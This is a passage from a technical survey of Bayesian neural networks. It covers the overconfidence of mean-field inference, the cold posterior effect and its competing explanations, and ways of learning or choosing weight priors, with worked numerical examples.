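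Deeper networks don't have this restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. But training did not find good solutions. They compared the standard deviation of each approximation with that of the limiting Gaussian process along a line joining two clusters. Between the clusters, the approximations were often overconfident by a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started from weights that gave the right uncertainty, further training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

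The missing uncertainty hurts active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a dataset of 11,934 measurements from ship engines. They started from five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

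| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer: chosen at random | Four hidden layers: chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers: chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error to about a third with exact inference in the wide limit. With mean-field inference in a shallow network, it did much worse than choosing at random, because it never selected an example from the clusters closest to the origin. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) cites the missing uncertainty between clusters as a reason to put the prior on the unknown distribution of the data instead of on the weights.

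### Wide mean-field networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference chooses the distribution $q$ over the weights that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q, p).$$

The first term of the variational objective increases as the approximate posterior $q$ fits the data better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p$. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the penalty dominates in very wide networks if the noise is Gaussian and the activation function is odd, like tanh. As the width grows, the best mean-field predictive distribution converges to the prior predictive distribution, even at the training inputs.

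The proof compares the divergence from the prior needed to fit the data with the resulting improvement in fit. If the first-layer weights of a tanh network have mean zero, each hidden unit's average output is zero, because positive and negative values cancel. To get a nonzero average prediction, $q$ must shift the means of both the first-layer and the outgoing weights. With one hidden layer of $M$ units, the paper's bound implies that an average prediction of 1 at a typical standardized input requires a divergence of at least $1.5\sqrt{M/2}$. This is about 11 for 100 units, 106 for 10,000 and 1,061 for a million.

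The benefit does not grow with the width. The prior is one possible choice for $q$, with zero penalty and a fit to the data that stays finite as the network widens. The optimal $q$ must do at least as well overall, so its divergence from the prior cannot exceed a constant that depends only on the data and the likelihood. Beyond some width, shifting the average prediction by a useful amount would raise the penalty by more than it improves the fit.

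Coker and colleagues trained tanh networks on two observations, with outputs −1 and 1. Above about 1,000 hidden units, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero everywhere, although the exact posterior of the same wide network fits both observations. On real and simulated regression data, the error also grew with the width. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical bounds are too loose to be useful at the widths people normally train, but the predictions collapsed towards zero at much smaller widths than the bounds required.

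ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. Results on other datasets were mixed. But the fit worsened with width in every case they tried, so switching to ReLU does not solve the problem.

In a linear network, which has no activation function, the mean-field approximation can be compared exactly with the true posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated, standardized inputs. They proved that the best mean-field solution has at most one hidden unit with nonzero average weights, and none above a certain width. With 100 observations, 10 inputs, noise variance 1 and a least-squares weight vector of length 1, that width is 1,000 units. Above it, the average mean-field prediction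 is zero for every input, whereas the average prediction under the exact posterior of the infinitely wide network is 91% of the least-squares value. As the width grows further, the mean-field standard deviation approaches its prior value, which is 3.3 times the exact standard deviation.

One remedy is to give the data extra weight. This is related to the cold posteriors discussed in the next section. Zhang and Randrianarisoa found that, in wide linear networks, the extra weight can recover either the exact mean or the exact variance, but no weighting schedule of the form they studied recovers both.

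## Cold posteriors and what they reveal about the prior

Giving the data extra weight also helps Bayesian networks that do not use mean-field inference. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posteriors of an image classifier and a text classifier and found that predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior, making it "cold". Bayes' rule does not include this step, so the improvement points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the computation. Researchers still disagree about which one is responsible.

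### What cooling does to the posterior

A cold posterior raises the ordinary posterior to a power greater than one:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a term from physics, where a state with energy $U$ has probability proportional to $e^{-U/T}$. At $T = 1$ the formula is Bayes' rule. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, which training with weight decay is meant to find. A temperature above 1 gives a "warm" posterior, which is more spread out than the one at $T = 1$.

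At $T = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. The likelihood has one factor per training example, so its tenth power is the likelihood of a dataset that contains every example ten times. The tenth power of a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{10\,w^2}{2s^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\,(s^2/10)}\right),$$

which is a Gaussian with a tenth of the variance. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ therefore counts every example ten times and cuts the prior variance tenfold.

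Variational methods usually apply the temperature only to the likelihood. Many papers reserve the word "tempered" for this version, and statisticians also call the result a power posterior. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with Gaussian priors, the two versions differ only in the prior variance. Tempering the likelihood under a prior with variance $s^2$ gives the same result as cooling the whole posterior under a prior with variance $s^2/T$.

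The one-slope model, with its single observation $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ and a prior variance of 1, shows the difference.

| Posterior | Mean of slope | Variance of slope | Standard deviation of the function at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (T = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.12 |
| Likelihood and prior cooled to T = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood alone cooled to T = 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

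Cooling both the likelihood and the prior shrinks the error bar without changing the mean. Cooling only the likelihood also moves the mean towards 2, the value that fits the observation exactly.

### Why a correct model should not need cooling

Suppose the true weights are drawn from the prior and the outputs follow the likelihood. Then, given the data, a new output has exactly the distribution $p(y^* \mid x^*, D)$. The expected log probability of an outcome is highest when the predicted distribution equals the true one, so no other prediction from the same data can achieve a higher log probability on average over such problems.

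In the one-slope model, the ordinary posterior predicts a new $y$ at $x = 3$ with a standard deviation of 2.35, which matches the typical size of the errors over many slopes drawn from the prior. The posterior cooled to $T = 0.1$ makes the same central prediction with a standard deviation of 1.20. The errors are as large as before, so the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for assigning low probability to what happened, rises from 2.27 to 3.00.

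With plenty of data, the temperature should hardly matter. After a hundred observations at $x = 1$, the predictive standard deviation at $x = 3$ is 1.04 at $T = 1$ and 1.00 at $T = 0.1$, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from noise in $y$. A network trained on 50,000 images that still responds strongly to temperature is not behaving like a regular model with enough data. The direction of the response is also unusual. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians working on misspecified models had mostly studied temperatures above 1, which make the posterior concentrate more slowly.

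### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues used stochastic-gradient sampling with momentum. The sampler adds noise proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ at each step, so at $T = 0$ it becomes ordinary training. They ran it with a ResNet-20 for 1,500 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images and kept 27 networks. For the IMDB film reviews, they used a CNN-LSTM and kept seven networks. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior.

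At $T = 1$, the averaged ResNet-20 predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Below about $T = 0.1$, accuracy and cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood of the correct class) both improved clearly, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved two measures of uncertainty, the Brier score and the calibration error.

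In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), a ResNet-20 reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$. A method that nearly matched a cold posterior reached almost 94%, with close to half as many errors.

The effect was present but unnoticed in earlier papers. Wenzel and colleagues list four that sampled at temperatures from 0.2 down to less than 0.001, one because of a coding mistake and another inadvertently. Others had used variational inference and multiplied the Kullback–Leibler penalty by factors as small as $10^{-5}$, which amounts to tempering the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep learning method that performed well at $T = 1$.

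They then looked for the cause, starting with the sampler. Its momenta matched the distribution that a correct simulation should produce. They also generated data from the prior and sampled small ReLU networks with ten units per layer. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both predicted best at $T = 1$, as the theory requires. On the real datasets, however, temperatures below 1 predicted better at every batch size. They estimated that even an infinitely large ensemble at $T = 1$ would have a cross-entropy of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than the cold ensembles, so a longer run would not have changed this.

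The likelihood was harder to rule out as the cause of the cold posterior effect. Batch normalization, dropout and data augmentation all break the assumption that each example contributes one fixed likelihood term. A ResNet modified to remove these techniques still performed best with a cold posterior, although Wenzel and colleagues call that experiment slightly inconclusive. The film-review network met the assumption without modification and also showed the effect.

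The remaining explanation they considered was the prior, which had already done badly in their prior predictive check. Changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect, and the smallest variance they tried, 0.001, gave poor results at every temperature. Making a fully connected network wider or deeper lowered its best temperature. The posterior includes the prior only once but a likelihood term for every example, so a bad prior should do most harm when data are scarce. As the training set shrank, the posterior did deteriorate much faster than ordinary training on film reviews, but it held up better on CIFAR-10. Marek and colleagues cite a later study by Noci and colleagues in which the cold posterior effect was stronger on smaller datasets.

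### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

If the isotropic Gaussian prior causes the cold posterior effect, a better prior should make cooling unnecessary. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, tested this with priors based on the weights of ordinary trained networks. In fully connected networks, the trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so they tried Laplace and Student-t priors. In convolutional filters, weights at neighbouring pixels tended to be similar, so they tried a Gaussian prior whose correlation falls off as $e^{-d}$ with the distance $d$ between pixels. In a 3 × 3 filter, this gives neighbouring weights a correlation of 0.37 and weights in opposite corners a correlation of 0.06.

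They approximated each posterior with five chains of 2,700 passes through the data. The table summarizes error and likelihood relative to the isotropic Gaussian.

| Network and data | Prior | Performance | Cold posterior effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | Clearly better at T = 1 | Gone, or reversed |
| Convolutional, digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | Similar at T = 1, worse when cold | Gone |
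| Convolutional, digits and clothing | Correlated | Slightly better | About the same |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Heavy-tailed | Worse | Smaller |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated | Better, mostly when cold | Slightly larger |

The cold posterior effect is the gap in performance between the cold posterior and the ordinary one, so it can vanish because the ordinary posterior improved or because the cold one got worse. In the fully connected networks the ordinary posterior improved, as one would expect if the Gaussian prior had been the problem. In the convolutional networks the effect disappeared because heavy-tailed priors made the cold posteriors worse, which is no argument for heavy tails. In the ResNet, a prior that was better by every practical standard made the effect larger.

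Even for fully connected networks, the results are less consistent for uncertainty than for accuracy. Heavy-tailed priors made calibration worse on the digits and better on the clothing images. Detection of unfamiliar images stayed about the same for the digits and got worse for the clothing. On a set of standard regression problems, these priors brought little or no benefit. Fortuin and colleagues expect the best prior to depend on the architecture and the task.

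### Overstated label noise

Unlike a regression model, whose noise variance the modeller can adjust, a softmax classifier has no separate setting for label noise. Its predicted probability that two labels for the same image will disagree depends on the scale of its scores, and so indirectly on the prior and the data.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors imply far too much disagreement between labels for the same input. With two classes and an independent Gaussian prior of variance 1,000 on each class score, two labels for the same input differ 2% of the time, and cooling to $T = 0.01$ reduces this to about 0.4%. But 1,000 is a large variance. With a variance of 2, the value that He scaling gives in a ReLU network without biases, the labels differ about 30% of the time. People who label handwritten digits disagree much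 less often than that.

In Gaussian process regression, cooling multiplies both the kernel and the noise variance by $T$, so every cold posterior is exactly the ordinary posterior of some other model. Adlam and colleagues drew 100 points from a known process with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them with the correct kernel. The best temperature was 1 when they set the model's noise standard deviation to the true value, below 1 when they set it to 1, and above 1 when they set it to 0.01.

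They also found the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. This model has no individual weights to sample, so peculiarities of weight space cannot fully explain the effect.

The equivalence does not hold in classification. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, raising them to the tenth power gives 0.028 and 0.000006, which sum to far less than 1. A cold softmax is therefore not a probability distribution over the classes, and Wenzel and colleagues rejected Wilson and Izmailov's claim that cooling is just ordinary inference with a different likelihood.

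Marek and colleagues asked whether a legitimate prior could do the same job. Widening the Gaussian prior on the weights was not enough. Networks drawn from a wide prior are very confident, but after training on CIFAR-10 the posterior at $T = 1$ had low confidence whatever the width. So they added a prior on the network's predictions at the training images, building on an idea by Kapoor and colleagues. For one image with predicted class probabilities $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_K$, it adds

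$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1)\,\max(\log \hat y_k,\, v)$$

to the log density, where $v$ is a cut-off such as −10. Without the cut-off this is a Dirichlet prior, which becomes infinitely dense at completely confident predictions and gives an improper posterior over the weights. With $\alpha = 1$ the term disappears. Values below 1 favour predictions in which some classes have almost no probability.

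With $T = 1$ throughout, lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%. But below $\alpha = 0.8$, sampling from a random start failed and accuracy fell to chance. This threshold arises because, when a network is almost certain of a wrong class among ten, one step along the gradient of the log density raises the correct class's score in proportion to $\alpha$ and that wrong class's score in proportion to $9(1-\alpha) - 1$, which is larger when $\alpha$ is below 0.8. Sampling worked when it started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

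This experiment shows that a ResNet-20 can do well on CIFAR-10 without cooling. It is weaker evidence that the prior was the problem, because this prior, unlike one on the weights, contributes a term for every training image, so its influence does not fade as the dataset grows. Marek and colleagues make the overlap with the likelihood explicit with a second prior, proportional to $(\max_k \hat y_k)^{1/T - 1}$. When the most probable class is correct, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood $\hat y_y^{1/T}$, where $y$ is the correct class. Whether the mistake lies in the prior or the likelihood therefore depends partly on which of the two is defined to include the extra factor.

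### Curated labels

Aitchison offers a reason why the likelihood should be sharper than the softmax. The makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet kept only images with clear labels. Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network's probability for one person choosing class $y$ is $p(y \mid x, w)$, the probability that all of them choose it is

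$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which is the tempered likelihood with $T = 1/S$.

If a network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the probability that seven labellers all choose "cat" is 48%. For a network that gives "cat" 99.9%, it is 99.3%. A unanimous label therefore favours the more confident network by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.1 for a single label. Tempering only approximates this effect, because a complete likelihood would also include the images that the labellers rejected, which are usually lost. When Aitchison simulated curated data from a Gaussian process, the best temperature fell roughly, but not exactly, as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of labellers.

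Three experiments on real images match the theory to different degrees. The first used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by only about 20% on the random one.

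For the second, Aitchison trained on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The large cold posterior effect that appeared with one label per image almost disappeared. But fifty labels make the likelihood about fifty times stronger, which is nearly the same as tempering it. Aitchison accepts this but replies that Bayesian inference is supposed to use all the data. The result would still look much the same if the stronger likelihood were needed for a reason other than the one Aitchison proposes.

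Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels is a more demanding test of the curation explanation, which predicts that cooling should then stop helping. It did, and at high noise levels cooling did harm. Aitchison takes this as evidence against a fault in the weight prior, because label errors should not affect such a fault. But the theory of Adlam and colleagues makes the same prediction, because a likelihood that assumes too much label noise becomes adequate once the labels are that noisy.

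The strongest evidence against curation as the main cause comes from the HMC study of CIFAR-10. The images were still carefully curated, but according to Marek and colleagues, the posterior, sampled as exactly as possible, showed no cold posterior effect.

### Data augmentation

Unlike the 2020 experiments, the HMC study did not use data augmentation, which alters training images at random. Marek and colleagues report that when the HMC group repeated the 2020 experiments without augmentation, the cold posterior effect vanished. Fortuin and colleagues found that it almost vanished in their ResNet-20 when they removed augmentation.

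The usual explanation is that the likelihood miscounts augmented data. Wenzel and colleagues flipped each image at random, padded it by four pixels on every side and cropped it back to its original size, which gives 162 possible versions of each image (81 crops in two orientations). The sampler still weighted the likelihood as if there were 50,000 examples. If all the versions were independent evidence, the log-likelihood should be weighted 162 times as heavily, which corresponds to tempering at about $T = 0.006$. They are not independent, so the right factor is somewhere between 1 and 162. According to Marek and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues showed that the naive treatment undercounts the data and softens the likelihood, and that cooling compensates.

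Data augmentation seems to be the largest single cause of the cold posterior effect for ResNets on CIFAR-10, but not the only one. Nabarro and colleagues built a version of augmentation with a proper likelihood, and cooling still helped. Augmentation also cannot explain why cooling helped on the film reviews, because the 2020 experiments used a clean likelihood there.

Leaving augmentation out is not much of a remedy, because it makes the networks less accurate. Another option is to build augmentation into the prior. Fortuin and colleagues describe a proposal by van der Wilk and colleagues to restrict the prior to functions that give the same output for an image and its altered versions, which avoids having to decide how many examples an altered image counts as.

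### Underfitting and the choice of measure

Most of these explanations have one thing in common. According to Marek and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved that if a cold posterior predicts better, the ordinary posterior underfits. Part of the reason is a general property of tempering. Let $\beta = 1/T$ be the exponent on the likelihood. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] = \operatorname{Var}_\beta\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] \geq 0,$$

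so lowering the temperature always improves the average fit to the training data, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Underfitting is plain in the ResNet-20 of Marek and colleagues. At $T = 1$, sampled networks classified only 88% of the training images correctly, although the same network can reach 100%. This narrows the search without ending it, because a prior on implausible functions, an overstated noise level and undercounted images would all produce underfitting.

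Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, doubt that a single mistake explains the cold posterior effect. Bayes' rule updates beliefs about the weights but does not guarantee, with high probability, low error on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds do provide this kind of guarantee, by limiting the test error of a distribution over networks in terms of its training error and its divergence from the prior. The tightest of these bounds includes its own temperature. On this view, people who judge a posterior by test accuracy should expect to tune the temperature.

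Their experiments used the Laplace approximation on four image datasets, with ten networks trained on each and 100 weight samples per prediction. Test accuracy was almost always best at the coldest temperature, where the posterior has collapsed onto the single trained network. The likelihood was best under a cold, ordinary or warm posterior, depending on the dataset. Calibration could improve at intermediate temperatures, but this lowered accuracy except on the clothing images.

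Pitas and Arbel also found that, at a fixed temperature, accuracy depended on which trained network they built the approximation around. Because the data and the likelihood were the same each time, they conclude that temperature does more than repair a wrong likelihood. The result may reflect the approximation more than Bayesian inference, since a Laplace approximation takes its centre and width from a training run and an exact posterior does not depend on one.

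The measure used to tune the temperature matters a great deal for meaningful error bars. Cooling made detection of unfamiliar images worse in the smaller convolutional networks of Fortuin and colleagues, but better in their ResNet-20. A temperature tuned on ordinary test accuracy can therefore remove the disagreement among posterior samples that would have flagged an unfamiliar input.

### Cooling as a correction for mean-field inference

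Cooling can also help when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. Odgers and colleagues showed this for Bayesian linear regression, where mean-field inference overstates the predictive variance in the directions where the training data lie. Under a Gaussian prior, cooling the target posterior to temperature $T$ leaves the mean of the mean-field approximation unchanged and multiplies its variance by $T$, so a suitable temperature can cancel the excess variance.

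The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows while the data stay on one line. Suppose all $P$ inputs are always equal and scaled so that each input vector has length 1. There are 100 observations, and the noise and prior variances are both 1. The exact posterior in the training direction is the same for any $P$. The last two columns give the temperature at which the mean-field variance equals the exact variance.

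| Number of inputs | Exact standard deviation, training direction | Mean-field standard deviation, training direction | Matching T, training direction | Matching T, unseen direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 inputs, the mean-field standard deviation is still almost the prior's value of 1 after a hundred observations, because the data constrain only the sum of the weights and so barely constrain each one individually. A temperature of about 0.01 corrects the predictions for inputs like the training data, but it makes predictions in unseen directions ten times too confident, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the exact value of 1.

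Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on standard regression datasets, using 500 fixed basis functions so they could calculate the exact posterior. On ordinary test data, the best match came at a temperature below 1 by every measure of distance they tried. For data unlike the training set, the best temperature was always higher, often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks on a sine curve with a mean-field method, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16, although both fitted the curve reasonably well.

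In this setting, Odgers and colleagues recommend cooling the whole posterior, because tempering the likelihood alone would also shift the mean, which mean-field inference already gets right. If the cause is a wrong prior or likelihood, they recommend tempering the likelihood instead. The right correction therefore depends on the cause, which cannot be identified from a better score after cooling.

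### Four prior families and seven inference methods

If the prior is the main cause of the cold posterior effect, changing it should change the effect under any inference method. If approximate inference is the main cause, the effect should vary between methods and depend little on the prior.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) combined Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven inference methods on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Two of the methods were versions of mean-field variational inference, and one was a Laplace approximation, which they could run only with the priors that its software supports. The other four train several networks together, two by making their weights differ and two by making their outputs differ. They used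 no data augmentation and ran every setting three times.

Within each method, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped, even though a Cauchy prior has vastly heavier tails than a Gaussian. The other three measures, which include likelihood and calibration, gave the same picture. The choice of method made a large difference:

| Inference method | Cold posterior effect | Overall performance |
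| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-field variational inference | Pronounced | Weakest, even at its best temperature |
| Laplace approximation | Mixed | Good likelihood, poor calibration |
| Several networks with differing weights | Weak | Strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Several networks with differing outputs | Slight | Strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |

Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and only then spend effort choosing among simple priors.

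The strong effect under mean-field inference fits the account of Odgers and colleagues, and augmentation cannot have caused it here. The weak effect in the groups of networks is harder to interpret. A cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as $T$ approaches zero, and a small group of networks near the peaks of the posterior already resembles one. Such a method may be insensitive to temperature because it represents little of the posterior's spread, in which case it would be insensitive to the prior too.

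Cheng and colleagues say that their results do not mean that priors are unimportant. They tested only simple priors on individual weights, with one fixed setting per family, so a Cauchy prior with a better scale might have done better. Their search over learning rates and batch sizes was small, and they chose settings by accuracy, possibly at the expense of good uncertainty estimates. They did not test correlated priors, priors on functions or learned priors.

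Fortuin and colleagues found that priors could matter a lot, but this contrasts less with the earlier result than it seems to. Their main results come from long sampling runs that follow the posterior closely. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field inference, the prior made little difference too. A mean-field Gaussian has light tails and independent weights whatever the prior, so it cannot reproduce the heavy tails or correlated weights that distinguish these priors.

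The architectures differ as well. Heavy-tailed priors clearly improved the ordinary posterior only in fully connected networks, whereas Cheng and colleagues used convolutional networks and a ResNet. In the earlier study, the priors also performed similarly in convolutional networks at $T = 1$. Neither study tested whether a heavy-tailed prior still helps a fully connected network when a faster approximation replaces the long sampling runs.

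## Learning weight priors from data

A modeller can learn the scale of a weight prior from the training set or datasets from related tasks, instead of fixing it in advance as Cheng and colleagues did.

### Choosing the prior variance by marginal likelihood

The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is $p(D \mid s^2)$ for a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$. The modeller computes it for different variances and picks the one that makes it largest. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes or type-II maximum likelihood.

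In the one-slope model, an output at $x = 1$ has variance $1 + s^2$ before any data arrive. The table gives the density of the observation $y = 2$.

| Prior variance | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.039 |

The narrowest prior scores poorly because it makes an output of 2 unlikely, and the broadest does because it spreads its probability over outputs from about −20 to 20, which leaves little for any one value. This comparison doesn't require a validation set.

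A neural network has no such closed form, so MacKay used the Laplace approximation:

$$\log p(D \mid s^2) \approx \log p(D \mid w_*) + \log p(w_* \mid s^2) + \frac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log\det H.$$

Here $w_*$ is the most probable setting of the $P$ weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(D, w)$ at $w_*$. The first term measures the fit, and the others measure roughly what share of the prior's volume the posterior occupies. With $s^2 = 100$, the best slope fits almost perfectly, with a density of 0.40, but the posterior is only a tenth as wide as the prior, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.04.

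MacKay trained a network, updated the prior variance and trained again. Immer, Bauer and colleagues made these updates within a single training run (*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, 2021). On larger problems, their algorithm pauses every five or ten passes through the data, estimates the marginal likelihood and takes 100 gradient steps on the prior variances, one for each layer. Since $H$ has $P^2$ entries, they keep only a simplified block for each layer, or only the diagonal. The diagonal version worked well, although MacKay had expected such versions to be "no good". With the block version, training took about twice as long as usual.

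On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with settings from earlier work reached 83.7% accuracy and an average test log-likelihood of −1.06. Learning the prior variances raised these to 86.1% and −0.60, and also improved calibration and the ability to detect images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Across about 40 architectures, the rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on clothing images. The method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian predictions on six of eight small regression datasets. On the yacht dataset, one of the other two, the version with the fullest form of $H$ had a negative log-likelihood of 5.89, against 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

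Arbel and colleagues report criticisms that the Laplace estimate is sensitive to the prior variance and describes only one of the posterior's many peaks, but they still consider it a reasonable way to choose models.

Even an exact marginal likelihood can't be used to learn the prior on a weight that has no effect on the training outputs. In the two-weight model where $x_2$ is always zero in training, the marginal likelihood is the same for every prior on $w_2$, yet that prior still sets the error bar wherever $x_2$ is not zero. The usual remedy is to give both weights the same prior variance and learn it from $w_1$. The error bar then depends on the assumption that the two weights are of similar size, which can't be checked against the training data.

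### Computing the marginal likelihood by nested sampling

Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, avoided the Laplace approximation by using nested sampling. The algorithm draws 1,000 weight settings from the prior, then repeatedly replaces the one with the lowest likelihood by a new draw with a higher likelihood. Each replacement removes about 0.1% of the remaining prior volume. Summing the discarded likelihoods, each multiplied by the prior volume removed with it, gives the marginal likelihood without assuming a shape for the posterior.

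The method needs a lot of computation, so Javid and colleagues used networks with at most 156 parameters. They compared 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior on 506 records of Boston house prices, training on half of the records and repeating the experiment for ten random splits. Models with a higher marginal likelihood generally had a lower test error. Tanh networks that learned their prior variances had a higher marginal likelihood and a lower test error than the same architectures with fixed variances.

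That last result may not be due entirely to the weight prior. Javid and colleagues standardized the prices to have variance 1, and the fixed models assumed a noise variance of 1 as well, enough to account for all the variation in prices. The models with learned prior variances also learned the noise level. The test error measures only the accuracy of the average prediction, so the study doesn't show that a higher marginal likelihood brings better error bars.

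### Hierarchical and sparse priors

That study learned the variances using hierarchical priors, which treat the prior variance as another unknown with its own distribution. Javid and colleagues tried one variance for the whole network, separate variances for the weights and biases of each layer, and separate variances for the inputs to each layer. The last option resembles a method of Neal's in which the variance for a useless input can shrink in the posterior until the network practically ignores that input.

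Sparse priors go further and assume that most weights hardly matter. The best known is the horseshoe, which gives each weight $w_k$ its own scale $\lambda_k$ and all weights a common scale $\tau$:

$$w_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2\lambda_k^2), \qquad \lambda_k \sim \mathcal{C}^+(0,1), \qquad \tau \sim \mathcal{C}^+(0,\tau_0^2).$$

$\mathcal{C}^+$ is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, which often produces values near zero and occasionally very large ones. With $\tau = 1$, about 6% of the $\lambda_k$ are below 0.1 and another 6% are above 10. In a regression with one observation per weight and noise variance 1, the posterior mean shrinks the estimate toward zero by at least 99% in the first group and by at most 1% in the second.

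Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the incoming weights of each hidden unit compete. The weight from input $k$ to unit $j$ has the prior

$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}), \qquad (\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha).$$

Unit $j$ has a variance budget of $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$, which the shares $\xi_{jk}$ divide among the $p$ inputs. With ten inputs, the average share is 10%, and the standard deviation of a share is 21 percentage points for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 3 points for $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one or two inputs usually take most of the budget, so the prior assumes that each unit depends on few inputs. Arnstad and colleagues report competitive predictions with far fewer effective parameters, and the advantage was clearest on moderately small datasets with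 correlated inputs.

With a sparse prior such as the horseshoe, a weight on an input that never varied in training keeps its prior distribution. When that input changes at test time, the predictions of most posterior samples barely change, while those of a few change drastically. Arnstad and colleagues put a soft limit on the unit scales, mainly to keep the sampler stable, and this also limits the extreme changes.

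Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, apply sparsity to the prior scales rather than to the weights themselves. When a weight's scale shrinks to zero, the weight becomes deterministic, but training can still adjust it. On standard regression datasets, networks with about half their parameters made deterministic performed about as well as fully random ones.

### Heavy tails as a substitute for tuning

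Other researchers study whether some prior needs no tuning. Their theorems concern the contraction rate, the speed at which the posterior closes in on the true function as the number of observations $n$ grows. At the best possible rate, the error falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $\beta$ is the function's smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and $d$ is the number of inputs. With $\beta = 2$ and 20 inputs, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. If the function is a composition of steps that each have the same smoothness and depend on only two variables, it takes eight times as much.

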